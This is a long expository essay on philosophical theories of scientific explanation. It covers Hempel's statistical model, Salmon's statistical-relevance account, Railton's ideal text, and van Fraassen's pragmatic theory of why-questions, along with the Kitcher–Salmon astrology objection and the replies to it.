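Hempel's solution was the requirement of maximal specificity. Roughly, an explanation must use the probability for the narrowest class in which accepted scientific knowledge places the case, unless narrowing the class makes no difference to the probability. For example, radon has a half-life of 3.82 days, so the law of decay makes it almost certain that between 2.4 and 2.6 milligrams of a ten-milligram sample will remain after 7.64 days. The explanation can ignore the sample's temperature, which does not affect its decay. But if someone measured the sample an hour before the end and found 2.7 milligrams, the explanation must include that measurement, which makes a final amount between 2.4 and 2.6 milligrams very unlikely. The requirement excludes classes that fix the probability by arithmetic alone.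 The probability of recovery among patients who recovered is 1, for instance, but this does not explain why they recovered.

The requirement removes the contradiction. Suppose two rival arguments about Jones both satisfied it, one giving recovery a probability of 0.95 and the other giving non-recovery the same probability. Given accepted knowledge, Jones would belong to both arguments' reference classes, and so to the narrower class of people in both. Recovery and non-recovery would then each need a probability of 0.95 in that narrower class, which is impossible because the two probabilities must add up to 1.

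But whether a statistical explanation is acceptable depends on what scientists know at the time. If a laboratory discovers that Jones's strain was resistant, the old explanation of his recovery is no longer acceptable, although all its premises are still true. Hempel and Oppenheim had required the explanans to be true so that an explanation would not be correct one year and incorrect the next. Hempel's statistical model has no corresponding standard that is independent of what people know.

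### The same facts for recovery and non-recovery

Jones might recover even though his strain is resistant. Hempel's model could not then explain his recovery, because the probability was low. Salmon proposed a different model, in which what matters is whether a fact changes the probability of the outcome. Within a class A, a factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B when

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

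An explanation on Salmon's model has three parts: the probability of the outcome in the whole class, a division of the class into groups that have different probabilities and that no other relevant factor could divide further, and the group the individual belongs to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a version of the streptococcus case in which only two factors matter, whether the patient took penicillin and whether the strain was resistant. That gives four combinations. Penicillin does nothing against a resistant strain, and the example assumes that untreated patients have the same chance of a quick recovery whichever strain they have. Three of the combinations therefore share one probability, and only treated patients with a non-resistant strain do better. This leaves two groups. Let the probability of a quick recovery be 0.5 among all patients and 0.1 among untreated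 patients with a resistant strain. If we suppose that it is 0.9 in the better group, that group must contain half of the patients:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Suppose an untreated patient with a resistant strain recovers quickly. On Salmon's model, we explain this by giving the overall probability of quick recovery (0.5), the probabilities for the two groups (0.9 and 0.1), and the fact that he was in the second group. Belonging to that group made his quick recovery less likely, but it is still part of the explanation. The same statement also explains why another untreated patient with the same strain does not recover quickly. Salmon accepted this consequence, although he knew many people would find it odd. He thought that if the outcome is truly a matter of chance and nothing else distinguishes the two patients, we understand the rare result as well as the common one.

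The mayor's case fits this model, since untreated syphilis raises the probability of paresis from zero to something small. Van Fraassen reports a case from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright that fits less well, in which someone sprays poison ivy with a defoliant that kills 90 per cent of the plants. The spraying is relevant to whether a plant survives, but nobody would say that a plant is alive because someone sprayed it. In another of Cartwright's examples, a cause fails the test of relevance. Suppose that syphilis and epilepsy can each lead to paresis with a probability of 0.1, and that every member of Jones's family has exactly one of the two diseases. If Jones gets paresis, learning that he had syphilis leaves the probability at 0.1, yet the syphilis seems to be exactly what explains his paresis.

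Trying to explain the individual outcome may be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that quantum mechanics explains only the probability that an atom will decay, not the decay itself. Physicists can deduce that probability from the theory, so no special model of statistical explanation would be needed. But on this view, the doctor would have explained only why the mayor was at risk, when the question was why he fell ill.

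Under Salmon's model, the inkwell explanation is also incomplete. To complete it, a speaker would have to know every factor that affects the chance of a spill and the right probabilities, which nobody who knocks over a bottle knows. The encyclopedia notes that statistical models of juvenile delinquency also fall far short of this requirement. Salmon dropped Hempel's demand for high probability, but his model again makes almost every ordinary explanation incomplete.

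### Railton's ideal text

Peter Railton, who wanted to keep Hempel's laws but drop expectability, offered a more general way to deal with incompleteness. He held that people explain an event by giving information about an ideal explanatory text, which sets out in full why the event occurred, though nobody needs to have written it. Kitcher applies this idea to Hempel's model. The ideal text would be a complete derivation from laws, and an ordinary "because" would explain the event if it told its audience something about that derivation, given what they already believed.

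This helps with the cave-man. He can tell us something about a text he could not write, just as a witness who saw only that a burglar limped can tell the police something about the burglar. We learn from him that the text mentions a knee and not, for instance, a cat. The same approach helps with the mayor, provided that the text need not make his paresis probable. If doctors one day find what distinguished him from syphilis patients who did not develop paresis, the text will include both that factor and his syphilis. If there is no such factor, the text will still include his syphilis, along with a low probability of paresis. In both cases, his doctor gives a correct part of the text by citing syphilis.

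"Information about the text" covers too much. The full explanation of the stain might fill ten volumes, or might not mention the curtains, but neither fact explains why the carpet is ruined. A defender of the account has to say which information explains. An obvious answer is information about what made a difference to the event, but people could give that whether or not there was an ideal text.

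The ideal text also needs standards for which derivations it can include. Kitcher points out that if any derivation that meets Hempel's conditions qualifies, then one of the ideal texts for the flagpole's height derives it from the length of the shadow. Railton's idea explains how a fragment can be correct when the speaker could not complete it, which ellipsis alone could not explain. But it leaves open what the complete explanation has to contain, so it only partly solves the problem of incompleteness.

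### Why the atom decayed at noon

Some why-questions may have no answer even in an ideal text. Suppose a uranium atom decays at noon and someone asks why it decayed then and not an hour later. Physicists who accept quantum mechanics as complete reject the question, because on their view nothing made the difference. Van Fraassen thinks a theory of explanation must account for such rejections as well as for asymmetry. He adds that Salmon's model fails here. The fact that the atom was uranium is statistically relevant to whether a decay happened at exactly noon, so on Salmon's account it should help explain the timing, which physics leaves unexplained.

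The question of why the mayor got paresis, when most people with syphilis do not, has the same form. In both cases something improbable happened, and nobody can say what set it apart from similar cases. Yet doctors do not reject the question about the mayor. They regard medicine as incomplete and hope to find an answer.

Scientists have changed their minds about which questions to reject. Kepler thought that any adequate theory of the heavens should explain why there are exactly six planets, but Newton's theory does not explain the number. Aristotelians asked followers of Galileo why a body keeps its velocity when no force acts on it, a question physicists now reject. Newton admitted that he had not found the cause of gravity, and later physicists came to regard the request for one as illegitimate. Scientists can also take up a question again after rejecting it. Chemists before Lavoisier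 explained the qualities of compounds, nineteenth-century chemists thought these needed no explanation, and chemists now explain them again.

Van Fraassen concludes that nobody can work out in advance which questions are legitimate. On his account, a question arises only if accepted background knowledge leaves room for an answer. That seems right about how scientists behave, but it could let those with a poor theory dismiss awkward questions. A doctor who believed that paresis develops at random in people with syphilis could reject the question about the mayor as firmly as a physicist rejects the one about the atom. The physicist has better grounds only if there is good evidence that quantum mechanics is complete, and Einstein was never persuaded that there was.

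## Van Fraassen's tower and the pragmatic account

Hot hydrogen glows in a few sharp colours instead of a continuous rainbow, and physicists explain this by the energy levels of the electron in each atom. We can see the colours through a prism, but we can't see the electrons. Scientific realists hold that science aims at theories that are true about both. Van Fraassen, in his constructive empiricism, holds that science aims only for empirical adequacy, which means being right about everything observable. In his sense, a physicist who accepts atomic theory works with it, answers questions in its terms and expects it to account for new phenomena, but she need only believe that it is empirically adequate.

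Explanation poses a problem for this view. Boyle's law describes how the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas vary together, but the kinetic theory explains why they do, by treating the gas as a collection of moving molecules. If this success gives scientists a reason to believe in molecules beyond the theory's fit with observation, then they have reason to believe more than that the theory is empirically adequate, and science seems to aim at more as well. So van Fraassen needs to say what an explanation adds to a good description without making that addition evidence that the theory is true.

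### False theories that explain

A realist can argue that science aims at explanations, that only true premises explain anything, and that science therefore aims at truth. Hempel and Oppenheim would have accepted the second premise, but van Fraassen rejects it. People say that Newton explained the tides and that Bohr explained the hydrogen spectrum, although both theories turned out to be false. An astronomer around 1900 could say that Newton's theory explained many planetary motions but seemed to get Mercury's orbit wrong. The realist can reply that Newton succeeded because he was right about the moon's pull. That reply works less well for Lorentz, whom van Fraassen credits with explaining why moving clocks run slow, since Lorentz relied on an ether that physicists have since given up.

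In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen rejects a subtler argument, that explanatory power is extra evidence for a theory. He holds that explanatory power is a pragmatic virtue, which gives people a reason to use a theory but no reason to believe it. He says the same of simplicity. Scientists prefer simple theories, but he thinks it absurd to suppose the world is more likely to be simple than complicated.

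He supports this with a case from quantum physics. Some atoms emit two photons at once, and whether one passes through a polarising filter is correlated with whether the other passes through a second, distant filter. Quantum theory predicts these correlations but gives no causal mechanism for them. Some physicists proposed hidden-variable theories to explain them, and these interested other physicists because they predicted slightly different correlations. According to van Fraassen, nobody insisted on an explanation that would leave every prediction of quantum theory unchanged. If explanatory power were a mark of truth, physicists should have wanted one anyway.

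The philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought that the history of science favoured realism. Physicists kept looking for the atomic structure behind spectra and the molecules behind the laws of heat when they could have stopped at formulas that fitted the data, and their persistence was very successful. Van Fraassen replies that it succeeded by producing theories that scientists have more reason to think empirically adequate. An empiricist can therefore recommend the search for explanations as strongly as a realist can.

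This defence works only if an explanation contains nothing beyond good description and the interests of the people who want it. Van Fraassen tries to show, with his theory of why-questions, that explanations contain nothing more.

### Topic, contrast class and relevance relation

Hempel thought an explanation was an argument, and Salmon thought it was a collection of relevant factors. For van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, it is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to begin by saying what such a question asks. His main example is a metal conductor in a power station that warps during a short circuit. Someone asks why it is warped. The words leave a good deal open, and the context has to supply the rest. He represents the complete question as a triple

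Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩

where Pₖ is the topic, X the contrast class and R the relevance relation.

The topic is the fact in question, that this conductor is warped. The contrast class contains the topic and its alternatives. The questioner may want to know why this conductor warped and not the one beside it, or why it warped instead of staying straight. "Why did Adam eat the apple?", an example van Fraassen takes from earlier writers on contrast, is ambiguous in the same way. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer if the question is why Adam ate the apple instead of handing it back to Eve. It doesn't explain why he ate the apple and not some other fruit in the garden, because any fruit would have satisfied his hunger.

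Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, describes how a contrast helps the person answering a why-question. He borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who went to see the play *Jumpers*. Lipton's preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he went out at all. Gijsbers says the narrower question is easier to answer because Lipton can assume that he went to one of the two plays, which he can't do when asked only "Why did you see *Jumpers*?"

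Gijsbers also finds a confusion in the literature about the mayor's disease. Smith and Jones could both have developed paresis, whereas Adam could not both eat the apple and hand it back untouched. "Why did Smith rather than Jones get paresis?" is therefore two questions, why Smith got it and why Jones didn't, and a good answer applies the same generalisation to each man. Van Fraassen would need to make a small change, no longer treating the mayor and his brothers as a single contrast class, without affecting the rest of his theory.

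A contrast class alone does not rule out explaining a flagpole's height by the length of its shadow. The philosopher Bengt Hannson had proposed that an answer is good if, given that answer, the topic is more probable than the average member of the contrast class. But given the length of the shadow and the angle of the sun, the pole's actual height is far more probable than any other height, so the shadow counts as a good explanation under Hannson's test. Van Fraassen concluded that a question must also include a relevance relation, which specifies the kind of reason being requested.

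With the conductor, someone may want the events leading up to the warping, such as an engineer closing the wrong switch or moisture condensing inside it. Someone who already knows about the short circuit may want the standing conditions that allowed it to bend the metal. The answer is then the earth's magnetic field, whose vertical part at the power station is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ tesla. The conductor is two metres long and weighs half a kilogram, and the current briefly reached a million amps, so the force on it was

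F = (5 × 10⁻⁵) × 2 × 10⁶ = 100 newtons.

That is enough to accelerate half a kilogram at 200 metres per second squared, about twenty times the acceleration due to gravity. A third person, perhaps through a misunderstanding, may want to know what purpose the warping serves in running the station. Similarly, whether we say that blood circulates because the heart pumps it or in order to carry oxygen to the tissues depends on what the questioner wants to know.

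A direct answer has the form "Pₖ, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Van Fraassen holds that anyone who gives this answer asserts that Pₖ is true, that the other members of X are false and that A is true. He says that "because" signals only that A stands in the relation R to the topic and its contrast class, and adds no further claim about causes or about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a milkman's clatter woke a man at seven and he got up. If someone asks for the events that led to his getting up, he can say "because of the milkman". If the question is about his motive, he should say that he had none and got up from habit, even though the same clatter woke him.

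### When the question arises

The logician Nuel Belnap defined a presupposition of a question as anything that all its direct answers imply. "Did you wear the black hat yesterday or the white one?" presupposes that the woman wore at least one of them, and if she wore neither, she can only correct the question. When van Fraassen applies this definition to why-questions, he finds three presuppositions:

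1. The topic is true.
2. No other member of the contrast class is true.
3. At least one proposition that bears the relevance relation to the topic and contrast class is true.

He calls the first two the central presupposition. Whether a question arises depends on K, the theories and facts that the people in the conversation accept. K must imply the central presupposition, and it must not imply that any of the three is false. K need not imply the third, so an engineer can ask why the conductor warped before she has any idea of the cause, as long as nothing she accepts rules out there being one.

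The third presupposition separates the mayor's case from the uranium atom's. Medicine does not settle whether it is true, while quantum mechanics, if physicists take the theory to be complete, implies that it is false.

Van Fraassen holds that a person can ask a question that presupposes unobservable things without believing in them. If a physicist asks why hydrogen atoms emit photons at only certain frequencies, her question presupposes that there are hydrogen atoms and that they emit photons. According to van Fraassen, she need only accept atomic theory to ask it, and accepting a theory does not require believing all of it. He compares this with talk about a film. Two people leaving a Renoir film may argue about whether a man really seduced a woman, and one may say no, because in those days a kiss was an earthshaking event. They are speaking from within the world of the film, much as a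 physicist speaks from within her theory, though she does so for much longer and with much more at stake.

The comparison shows that the position is possible, but not that it describes physicists. The filmgoers know that the seduction is fiction and would say so if asked, but many physicists would say that hydrogen atoms exist.

### Grading the answers

A relevant answer can still be a bad one. If someone asks for the events leading up to the warping, "a witch cast a spell on it" is relevant, and we reject it only when we evaluate it. Van Fraassen evaluates an answer by how probable A is given K (the test the witch answer fails), how strongly A favours the topic over its alternatives, and how A compares with other answers to the same question. He admits to being less confident about this part of his theory than about the rest.

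To measure favouring, we must use only part of what we know. Our full background knowledge, K, already includes the fact that the conductor warped, so relative to K the warping has a probability of 1 and no answer could raise it. Van Fraassen calls the part we use K(Q). It contains general theories and some facts that don't imply the topic. He has no rule for choosing this part and says that nobody else has one either, so he adds it to the things that context determines.

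The best an answer can do is to imply, together with K(Q), that the topic is true and the alternatives are false. Failing that, it should shift the probabilities in the topic's favour, and it can do so even while making the topic less probable. Van Fraassen imagines a thousand possible outcomes, exactly one of which occurs. Someone asks why it was E₁. Before the answer, ten outcomes share nearly all the probability:

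P(E₁) = … = P(E₁₀) = 99/1000 = 0.099
P(E₁₁) = … = P(E₁₀₀₀) = 1/99,000 ≈ 0.00001

After the answer A, the probabilities are:

P(E₁ | A) = 90/1000 = 0.090
P(E₂ | A) = … = P(E₁₀₀₀ | A) = 910/999,000 ≈ 0.0009

The probability of E₁ has fallen from 0.099 to 0.090. But E₁ used to be only as probable as each of its nine rivals, and now it is about 99 times as probable as any of them. The example supports Salmon's view that a fact can explain an outcome while making it less probable. It also shows what was wrong with saying that a poison ivy plant is alive because someone sprayed it with defoliant. The spraying made survival less probable and death, the only alternative, more probable, so it didn't favour survival in any sense.

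The example fits van Fraassen's own description of favouring less well than he suggests. He says favouring depends on the topic's lowest odds against any alternative, which should go up, and the number of alternatives at those lowest odds, which should go down. The lowest odds go up from even to about 99 to 1, but the number of alternatives at the lowest odds also goes up, from nine to all 999. He offers no formula for weighing the two, so the verdict that A favours E₁, though convincing, rests on how the figures look.

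Overall probabilities can also hide the fact that an answer favours the topic. In an example from Cartwright, Tom has heart disease, as do half of all people and half of smokers. Among people who exercise, the rate is 1/8 overall and 1/6 for smokers, and among people who don't exercise, it is 3/4 overall and 1 for smokers. Smoking goes with more heart disease in both groups, but the difference disappears in the total because smokers exercise more than other people do. The figures imply that 60 per cent of smokers exercise, against 40 per cent of the whole population. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. To deal with it, van Fraassen adds the rule that if Tom must belong to one of several relevant groups, and an answer favours the topic whichever one he belongs to, then it favours the topic.

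The third evaluation compares answers. At a certain university, women had a lower rate of admission than men, so "because she is a woman" might seem to explain why Janet didn't get in. But each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, and women tended to apply to departments that turned most people away. Suppose Janet applied in history. Then

P(not admitted | history and woman) = P(not admitted | history).

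Once we know her department, her sex makes no further difference to the probability. Salmon says that her department screens off her sex. Her department is the better answer because it makes her sex irrelevant. Van Fraassen adds that only a rival answer to the same question can make an answer irrelevant in this way. If we already know that Paul murdered Peter somehow, a blow to the head adds nothing to the probability that Peter is dead, but it is still a good answer for someone who wants to know what physically killed him.

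None of these evaluations gives explanation a direction, because they use probabilities, and the length of the shadow makes the height of the pole as probable as the height makes the length. Van Fraassen agrees, and says that the problem of asymmetry is solved by his account of the question rather than his account of how to evaluate answers. The relevance relation alone must therefore determine the direction of explanation.

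### Sodium and its spectrum

Every chemical element has its own atomic structure and gives off its own pattern of light, or spectrum, when heated. According to atomic physics, a sample has the structure of sodium if and only if it has the spectrum of sodium. A chemist who is told a sample's atomic structure in answer to a question would not accept its spectrum as an equivalent answer, although each fact follows from the other.

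Van Fraassen noticed that this is a problem for a standard assumption in logic, that two propositions are identical if they are true in exactly the same possible circumstances. In every circumstance that atomic physics allows, the sample has the structure if and only if it has the spectrum. On the standard assumption, the two statements therefore express a single proposition, which cannot be both relevant and irrelevant to the same question. One solution is to consider circumstances that atomic physics forbids. Van Fraassen prefers to distinguish propositions by the facts that make them true. "It is raining or it isn't" and "it is snowing or it isn't" are both true whatever the weather, but on a wet day without snow, the rain makes the first true and the absence of snow makes the second true. So the chemist can ask for a certain kind of fact, such as one about atomic structure, and the statement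 about the spectrum will not count as an answer.

Van Fraassen credits the general idea to Aristotle, who distinguished four types of explanatory factor. Two facts may be equivalent according to an accepted theory and yet belong to different types. If the question is how something came about, one may describe part of how it came about while the other does not.

This gives the right answer about sodium, but it raises the question of why chemists ask for the structure and not the spectrum. They may just happen to be interested in the structure, or they may ask for it because it produces the spectrum. In the second case, the asymmetry would exist whatever their interests were.

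### The tower on the terrace

Van Fraassen saw that his view could be tested. If asymmetry comes from the relevance relation, and context sets the relevance relation, then a change of context should sometimes reverse an asymmetry. He first illustrates the role of context with a modern version of an example from Aristotle. A father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This answer is impudent if the father wanted to hear that guests are coming, but it is what he needs to know if the two are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit.

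The test is a short story. The narrator is staying in France with the Chevalier, who takes tea on his terrace at five o'clock. As a tower's shadow moves towards them, the narrator complains about its length. The Chevalier takes this as a question and explains that he had the tower built in 1930 to mark the place where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette. He made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 that year. Given that height, the position of the sun and the laws of light and trigonometry, the shadow has to be as long as it is.

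That night a housemaid tells the narrator a different story. The tower marks the spot where the Chevalier killed a maid he had loved madly, after she dallied with an English brigadier. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be tall enough for its shadow to reach the terrace. The housemaid then leaves the room through the wall.

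On the terrace, the height of the tower explained the length of its shadow, but in the housemaid's story the shadow's length seems to explain the tower's height. If both explanations are good, the direction of explanation has reversed, and van Fraassen takes this to support his view that the direction depends on context.

### The wish and the shadow

The obvious reply is that the Chevalier's wish for a shadow of a certain length explains the tower's height, and the shadow itself does not. He built the tower to a certain height because he had that wish, and the tower then cast the shadow, so no effect explains its cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this reply to several critics, including Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*.

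We can check this by changing the story. Suppose the Chevalier made a mistake in his trigonometry and the shadow always stops a yard short of the terrace. His wish for the shadow to cover the terrace, together with his mistake, still explains the tower's height, so the explanation doesn't depend on the shadow actually covering the terrace. The Chevalier's own explanation works the same way. "Because the Queen would have been 175" is short for his having wanted a foot of tower for every year, and her age affected the height only through that wish.

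Van Fraassen comes close to conceding this. When he introduces the story, he says that the relevance changes from one sort of efficient cause to another, the second being a person's desires. If the second explanation cites a desire, it doesn't cite the shadow, and the story contains two ordinary causal explanations of two different facts.

The story has another weakness as a test. Van Fraassen needed a case in which the context changes and the facts stay the same, but the Chevalier and the housemaid disagree about the facts. If the Chevalier is telling the truth, he chose the height to honour the Queen, and the shadow doesn't explain it even for a listener who cares about the terrace. If the housemaid is telling the truth, the vow explains the height even for a listener with no interest in it. The correct explanation therefore depends on what the Chevalier had in mind in 1930, not on what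 the listener wants to know.

Van Fraassen is right that context decides which kind of reason a question asks for. "Why is the tower so high?" can ask for a cause or a function, depending on the person's interests. According to the encyclopedia, the housemaid may be giving a functional explanation, one that cites what the tower's height is for. But someone who believes that causal explanation has a fixed direction can accept all of this. To show that the direction itself comes from people's interests, van Fraassen would need a case in which the question asks for causes throughout and the direction still changes. The tower is not such a case, and the ordinary flagpole is even less likely to be one, since nobody built it for its shadow.

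Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, defends van Fraassen's treatment of asymmetry and rejected questions, and argues that Kitcher and Salmon misunderstand the role of context. Context in this theory does include the accepted theories in K as well as the listener's interests. But if those theories specify what produces what, they supply the direction of a causal explanation, and the listener's interests only determine whether to ask for one. Van Fraassen also does not restrict which relations can serve as relevance relations, and Kitcher and Salmon based their main objection on this gap.

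Van Fraassen has a better argument against a fixed direction of explanation, based on claims about what would have happened. Suppose a fuse leads to a barrel of gunpowder. One person, thinking of the barrel, says that if Tom lit the fuse, there would be an explosion. Another, thinking of how careful Tom is, says there would be no explosion, because he would have disconnected the fuse first. Van Fraassen denies that they contradict each other, since each holds something different fixed. Similarly, in the flagpole case, "If the shadow were longer, the pole would have to be taller" sounds true to someone who holds the sun's position fixed. So anyone who wants to base the direction of explanation on such claims must say what to hold fixed rather than leave the choice to the speaker. That demand is legitimate, but it may be possible to meet it by specifying how the shadow gets longer. If someone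 lengthens it by digging away the ground where it falls, the pole's height doesn't change.

### Theory, fact and context

Van Fraassen concludes that explanation relates three things, a theory, a fact and a context, and that philosophers went wrong at the start by treating it as a relation between only the first two. "Newton's theory explains the tides" is short for "Newton's theory supplies a good answer to a question about the tides that has a certain contrast class and relevance relation". The short statement leaves out the context, just as "Anna is a daughter" leaves out whose daughter she is.

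Van Fraassen illustrates the role of context with the philosopher N. R. Hanson's example of a death on the road. A physician gives the cause as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and a town planner as the tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen argues that these answers cannot be added together into one complete explanation, because that would mean holding the same factors fixed and varying them at once. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and points out that the accident need not have happened if the driver had been able to see, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and points to the brakes. Van Fraassen adds that an omniscient being without interests would have all the information anyone might need for an answer, but no explanations, because it would never ask why.

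Hempel could accept the road accident example, since he never denied that interests decide which fact someone wants explained. Van Fraassen's tower was the main argument for the stronger claim, which Hempel rejected, that interests also decide what counts as an explanation of that fact.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two meanings of "pragmatic". An account of explanation is pragmatic in the first sense if it ties explanation to something useful. Hempel's account qualifies because a derivation from laws helps people to predict. An account is pragmatic in the second sense, as van Fraassen's is, if defining explanation requires mentioning context or the interests of particular people. The encyclopedia criticizes van Fraassen for arguing for his account partly by calling explanation an application of science, which is a point about usefulness, the first sense.

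Van Fraassen argues that if explanation is relative to context, no theory has explanatory power as such. Engineers use theories to control bridges, engines and rivers, but it would be silly to speak of a theory's "control power" as if it were a single property. People likewise use theories to satisfy many different requests for information, and the information is ordinary description. If someone asks why oil prices rose, the answer consists of facts about oil supplies, producers and consumption that would also have answered a series of "what" questions. An explanatory success is therefore a success in describing, and he thinks it provides no evidence for a theory beyond the evidence that the theory describes the phenomena adequately.

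That conclusion does not follow from relativity to context alone. Anna is a daughter only in relation to her parents, but who her parents are is a fact that does not depend on anyone's interests. Explanation might be relative in the same harmless way. The claim that explanations consist of descriptive information does not support the conclusion much either, because a realist can agree and add that some of this information describes atoms and molecules. The dispute is then about whether anyone has good reason to believe those descriptions, as it was before why-questions were introduced.

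But constructive empiricism doesn't need the tower. Van Fraassen could allow that atomic theory represents the structure of sodium as producing its spectrum and not the reverse, and that this settles which explains the other, whatever anyone wants to know. He is already willing to draw a similar distinction relative to an accepted theory, namely Salmon's distinction between real causal processes, such as a moving car, and mere appearances of one, such as the car's moving shadow. He would lose his pragmatic explanation of asymmetry, but a constructive empiricist can accept a theory in which causes have a direction, and use it to explain things, while believing only what it implies about observable events, without having to believe in electrons.

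## A death explained by the stars: the limits of the pragmatic account

Suppose someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and not on another day of that year, and wants an answer in terms of astral influence. An astrologer can reply with a true description of where the sun, moon and planets stood. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon used this case in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* to argue that van Fraassen cannot reject the reply. In his theory, context determines the relevance relation, which fixes what kind of reason counts as an answer to a why-question, and they could find no limit on what that relation could be.

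Kitcher and Salmon thought the theory was the best available account of how context shapes the way people give and receive explanations, but they denied that context is enough to make an answer an explanation.

### How any truth explains any other

The argument doesn't need the stars. Kitcher later gave a version that works for any two true propositions, and it can be set out in seven steps:

1. An explanation is an answer to a why-question, which consists of a topic, a contrast class and a relevance relation.
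2. A proposition is relevant to the question if it bears that relation to the topic and contrast class. Nothing else matters.
3. Van Fraassen's definitions put no condition on the relation, so any relation will do, even one that somebody invents by listing the things it holds between.
4. Take two true propositions, A and B. Let the contrast class X contain only B and its denial, and let the relation R hold between A and the pair ⟨B, X⟩ and between nothing else. In symbols, X = {B, not-B} and R = {⟨A, ⟨B, X⟩⟩}.
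5. The question ⟨B, X, R⟩ arises for anyone who accepts B and accepts nothing that rules out A.
6. The only direct answer to this question is "because A".
7. So for any two truths, there is a context in which the first is the only explanation of the second.

If B is Kennedy's death on 22 November and A is the fact that the Danube flows into the Black Sea, it follows that A explains B. Nobody believes this, so one of the first three steps must be wrong, and Kitcher and Salmon think it is the third. Their astrological example has the same form but uses a less arbitrary relation. The contrast class contains 365 propositions, one for each day of 1963 on which Kennedy might have died, and the relation R is astral influence.

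### Grading the astrologer's answer

Van Fraassen can reply that these answers, though relevant, would score poorly when he evaluates how probable they are, how well they favour the topic and how they compare with rival answers. The answer about the Danube fails to favour the topic because it doesn't change the probability that Kennedy died on that day. The answer "because the Danube flows into the Black Sea and Kennedy died on 22 November" does imply the topic, but van Fraassen could reasonably bar answers that contain the topic.

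How well the astrologer's answer does depends on which moment he describes. In Cani's version, he gives the positions of the planets and stars on the day Kennedy was born. Nothing in modern science connects those positions with the date of anyone's death, so the answer doesn't change the probability that Kennedy would die on any given day of 1963, and it fails too.

In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the astrologer gives the positions at the moment of death. The sun moves about one degree a day against the stars and takes a year to come round again, so its position when Kennedy died picks out a single day of 1963. Let A be a report of that position. Suppose the background knowledge used in grading includes astronomy and favours no day of the year over any other. Then

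P(B) = 1/365 and P(B | A) = 1.

The answer implies the topic and rules out the alternatives, so it favours the topic as strongly as any answer could. It is also certain, since anyone can check it in an almanac. No other answer to the question can be better. A report of the shooting is not about astral influence, so it answers a different question, and another report about the sky could at best be equally good.

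The sun's position gets full marks because it works as a calendar. We can infer the fact to be explained from it, just as we can infer a flagpole's height from its shadow, and van Fraassen's grades measure only how well an answer supports such an inference. The grades therefore rule out answers that cite the Danube or the birth chart, but not one that cites the sky at the time of death. To rule out that answer, van Fraassen has to reject the question before grading any answers to it.

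### The dilemma

Suppose van Fraassen does limit the relevance relation, for instance to causation. Two theories could still make the same predictions about everything observable, and so be equally adequate empirically, while one describes what produces the phenomena and the other only lists them. Only the first provides answers to why-questions. Kitcher and Salmon conclude that van Fraassen must either accept that anything can explain anything or admit that theories can have an objective virtue besides fitting the phenomena. Realists want such a virtue because, as Cani notes, it would let them choose between theories that fit the observations equally well.

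The second option may be less damaging to van Fraassen than Kitcher and Salmon suggest. He could treat the extra virtue as he treats simplicity, as a reason to use a theory but not to believe it. To rule that out, they need the further premise that explanatory success is a sign of truth.

Finding the right limit is also harder than seeing the need for one. Kitcher shows this by translating Hempel's account into van Fraassen's terms. On this translation, a proposition is relevant only if it contains a law and, by means of that law, implies that the topic is true and the alternatives are false. That relation excludes the Danube but readmits the derivation of a flagpole's height from its shadow. Kitcher concludes that the central task for a theory of explanation is to say which relevance relations are genuine. He leaves open whether one set of relations applies to all sciences at all times.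 He and Salmon had suggested that the set might vary with the branch of science and its stage of development.

### What accepted science rules out

Van Fraassen's defenders answer that he had already supplied a limit. Earlier in *The Scientific Image* he wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", and that context chooses only among the scientifically relevant factors. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, credit the philosopher Alan Richardson with noticing that Kitcher and Salmon had misread van Fraassen on this point. Kitcher and Salmon had quoted the passage but applied it only to grading answers. Astrology is not part of accepted science, so van Fraassen would reject the question about Kennedy, as Kitcher and Salmon recommended. Lloyd and Anderson call it a logical error to criticise how a theory grades answers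 to a question that everyone agrees should be rejected.

This reply deals with the sun's perfect marks, but it needs a qualification. Cani argues that the astrological question cannot arise because accepted background knowledge contains no astrology. On van Fraassen's own definition, however, the background knowledge must imply that the question has no true answer. Whether modern science implies this depends on how the questioner specifies the relation R. If R is a real influence of the stars on human lives, scientists deny that it exists, so nothing bears R to Kennedy's death and the question does not arise. If R is a bare list, as in step 4, then A bears it by definition and scientists have nothing to deny.

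Lloyd and Anderson see this difficulty and allow that a question may arise and still not deserve a direct answer when someone asks it as a request for scientific explanation. So to reject the listed relation, van Fraassen has to rely on his remark about scientific relevance as well as his definition of when a question arises. That seems a fair reading of him, though it means that his formal theory cannot exclude the relation by itself.

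The remark rules out less than one might expect. Astronomers accept a lawful connection between the sun's position and the date, and physicists accept one between a shadow and a flagpole. If any accepted connection made a factor scientifically relevant, the account would again allow both unwanted explanations. Van Fraassen does say that the factors must be relevant "in certain special ways", but he must then either specify those ways or rely on scientists in each field to identify them.

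Lloyd and Anderson use an example about smoking to show how such trust would work. Only one member of a group under study develops lung cancer, and Bill asks what in the group's smoking histories explains this. Jane accepts a medical theory on which smoking matters, so she answers that the patient smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick is convinced that smoking has nothing to do with lung cancer. He may reject Bill's question if he justifiably holds a scientific theory on which smoking is irrelevant. But if he got his belief from a tarot reader, he has no right to reject the question and can say only that he doesn't know the answer.

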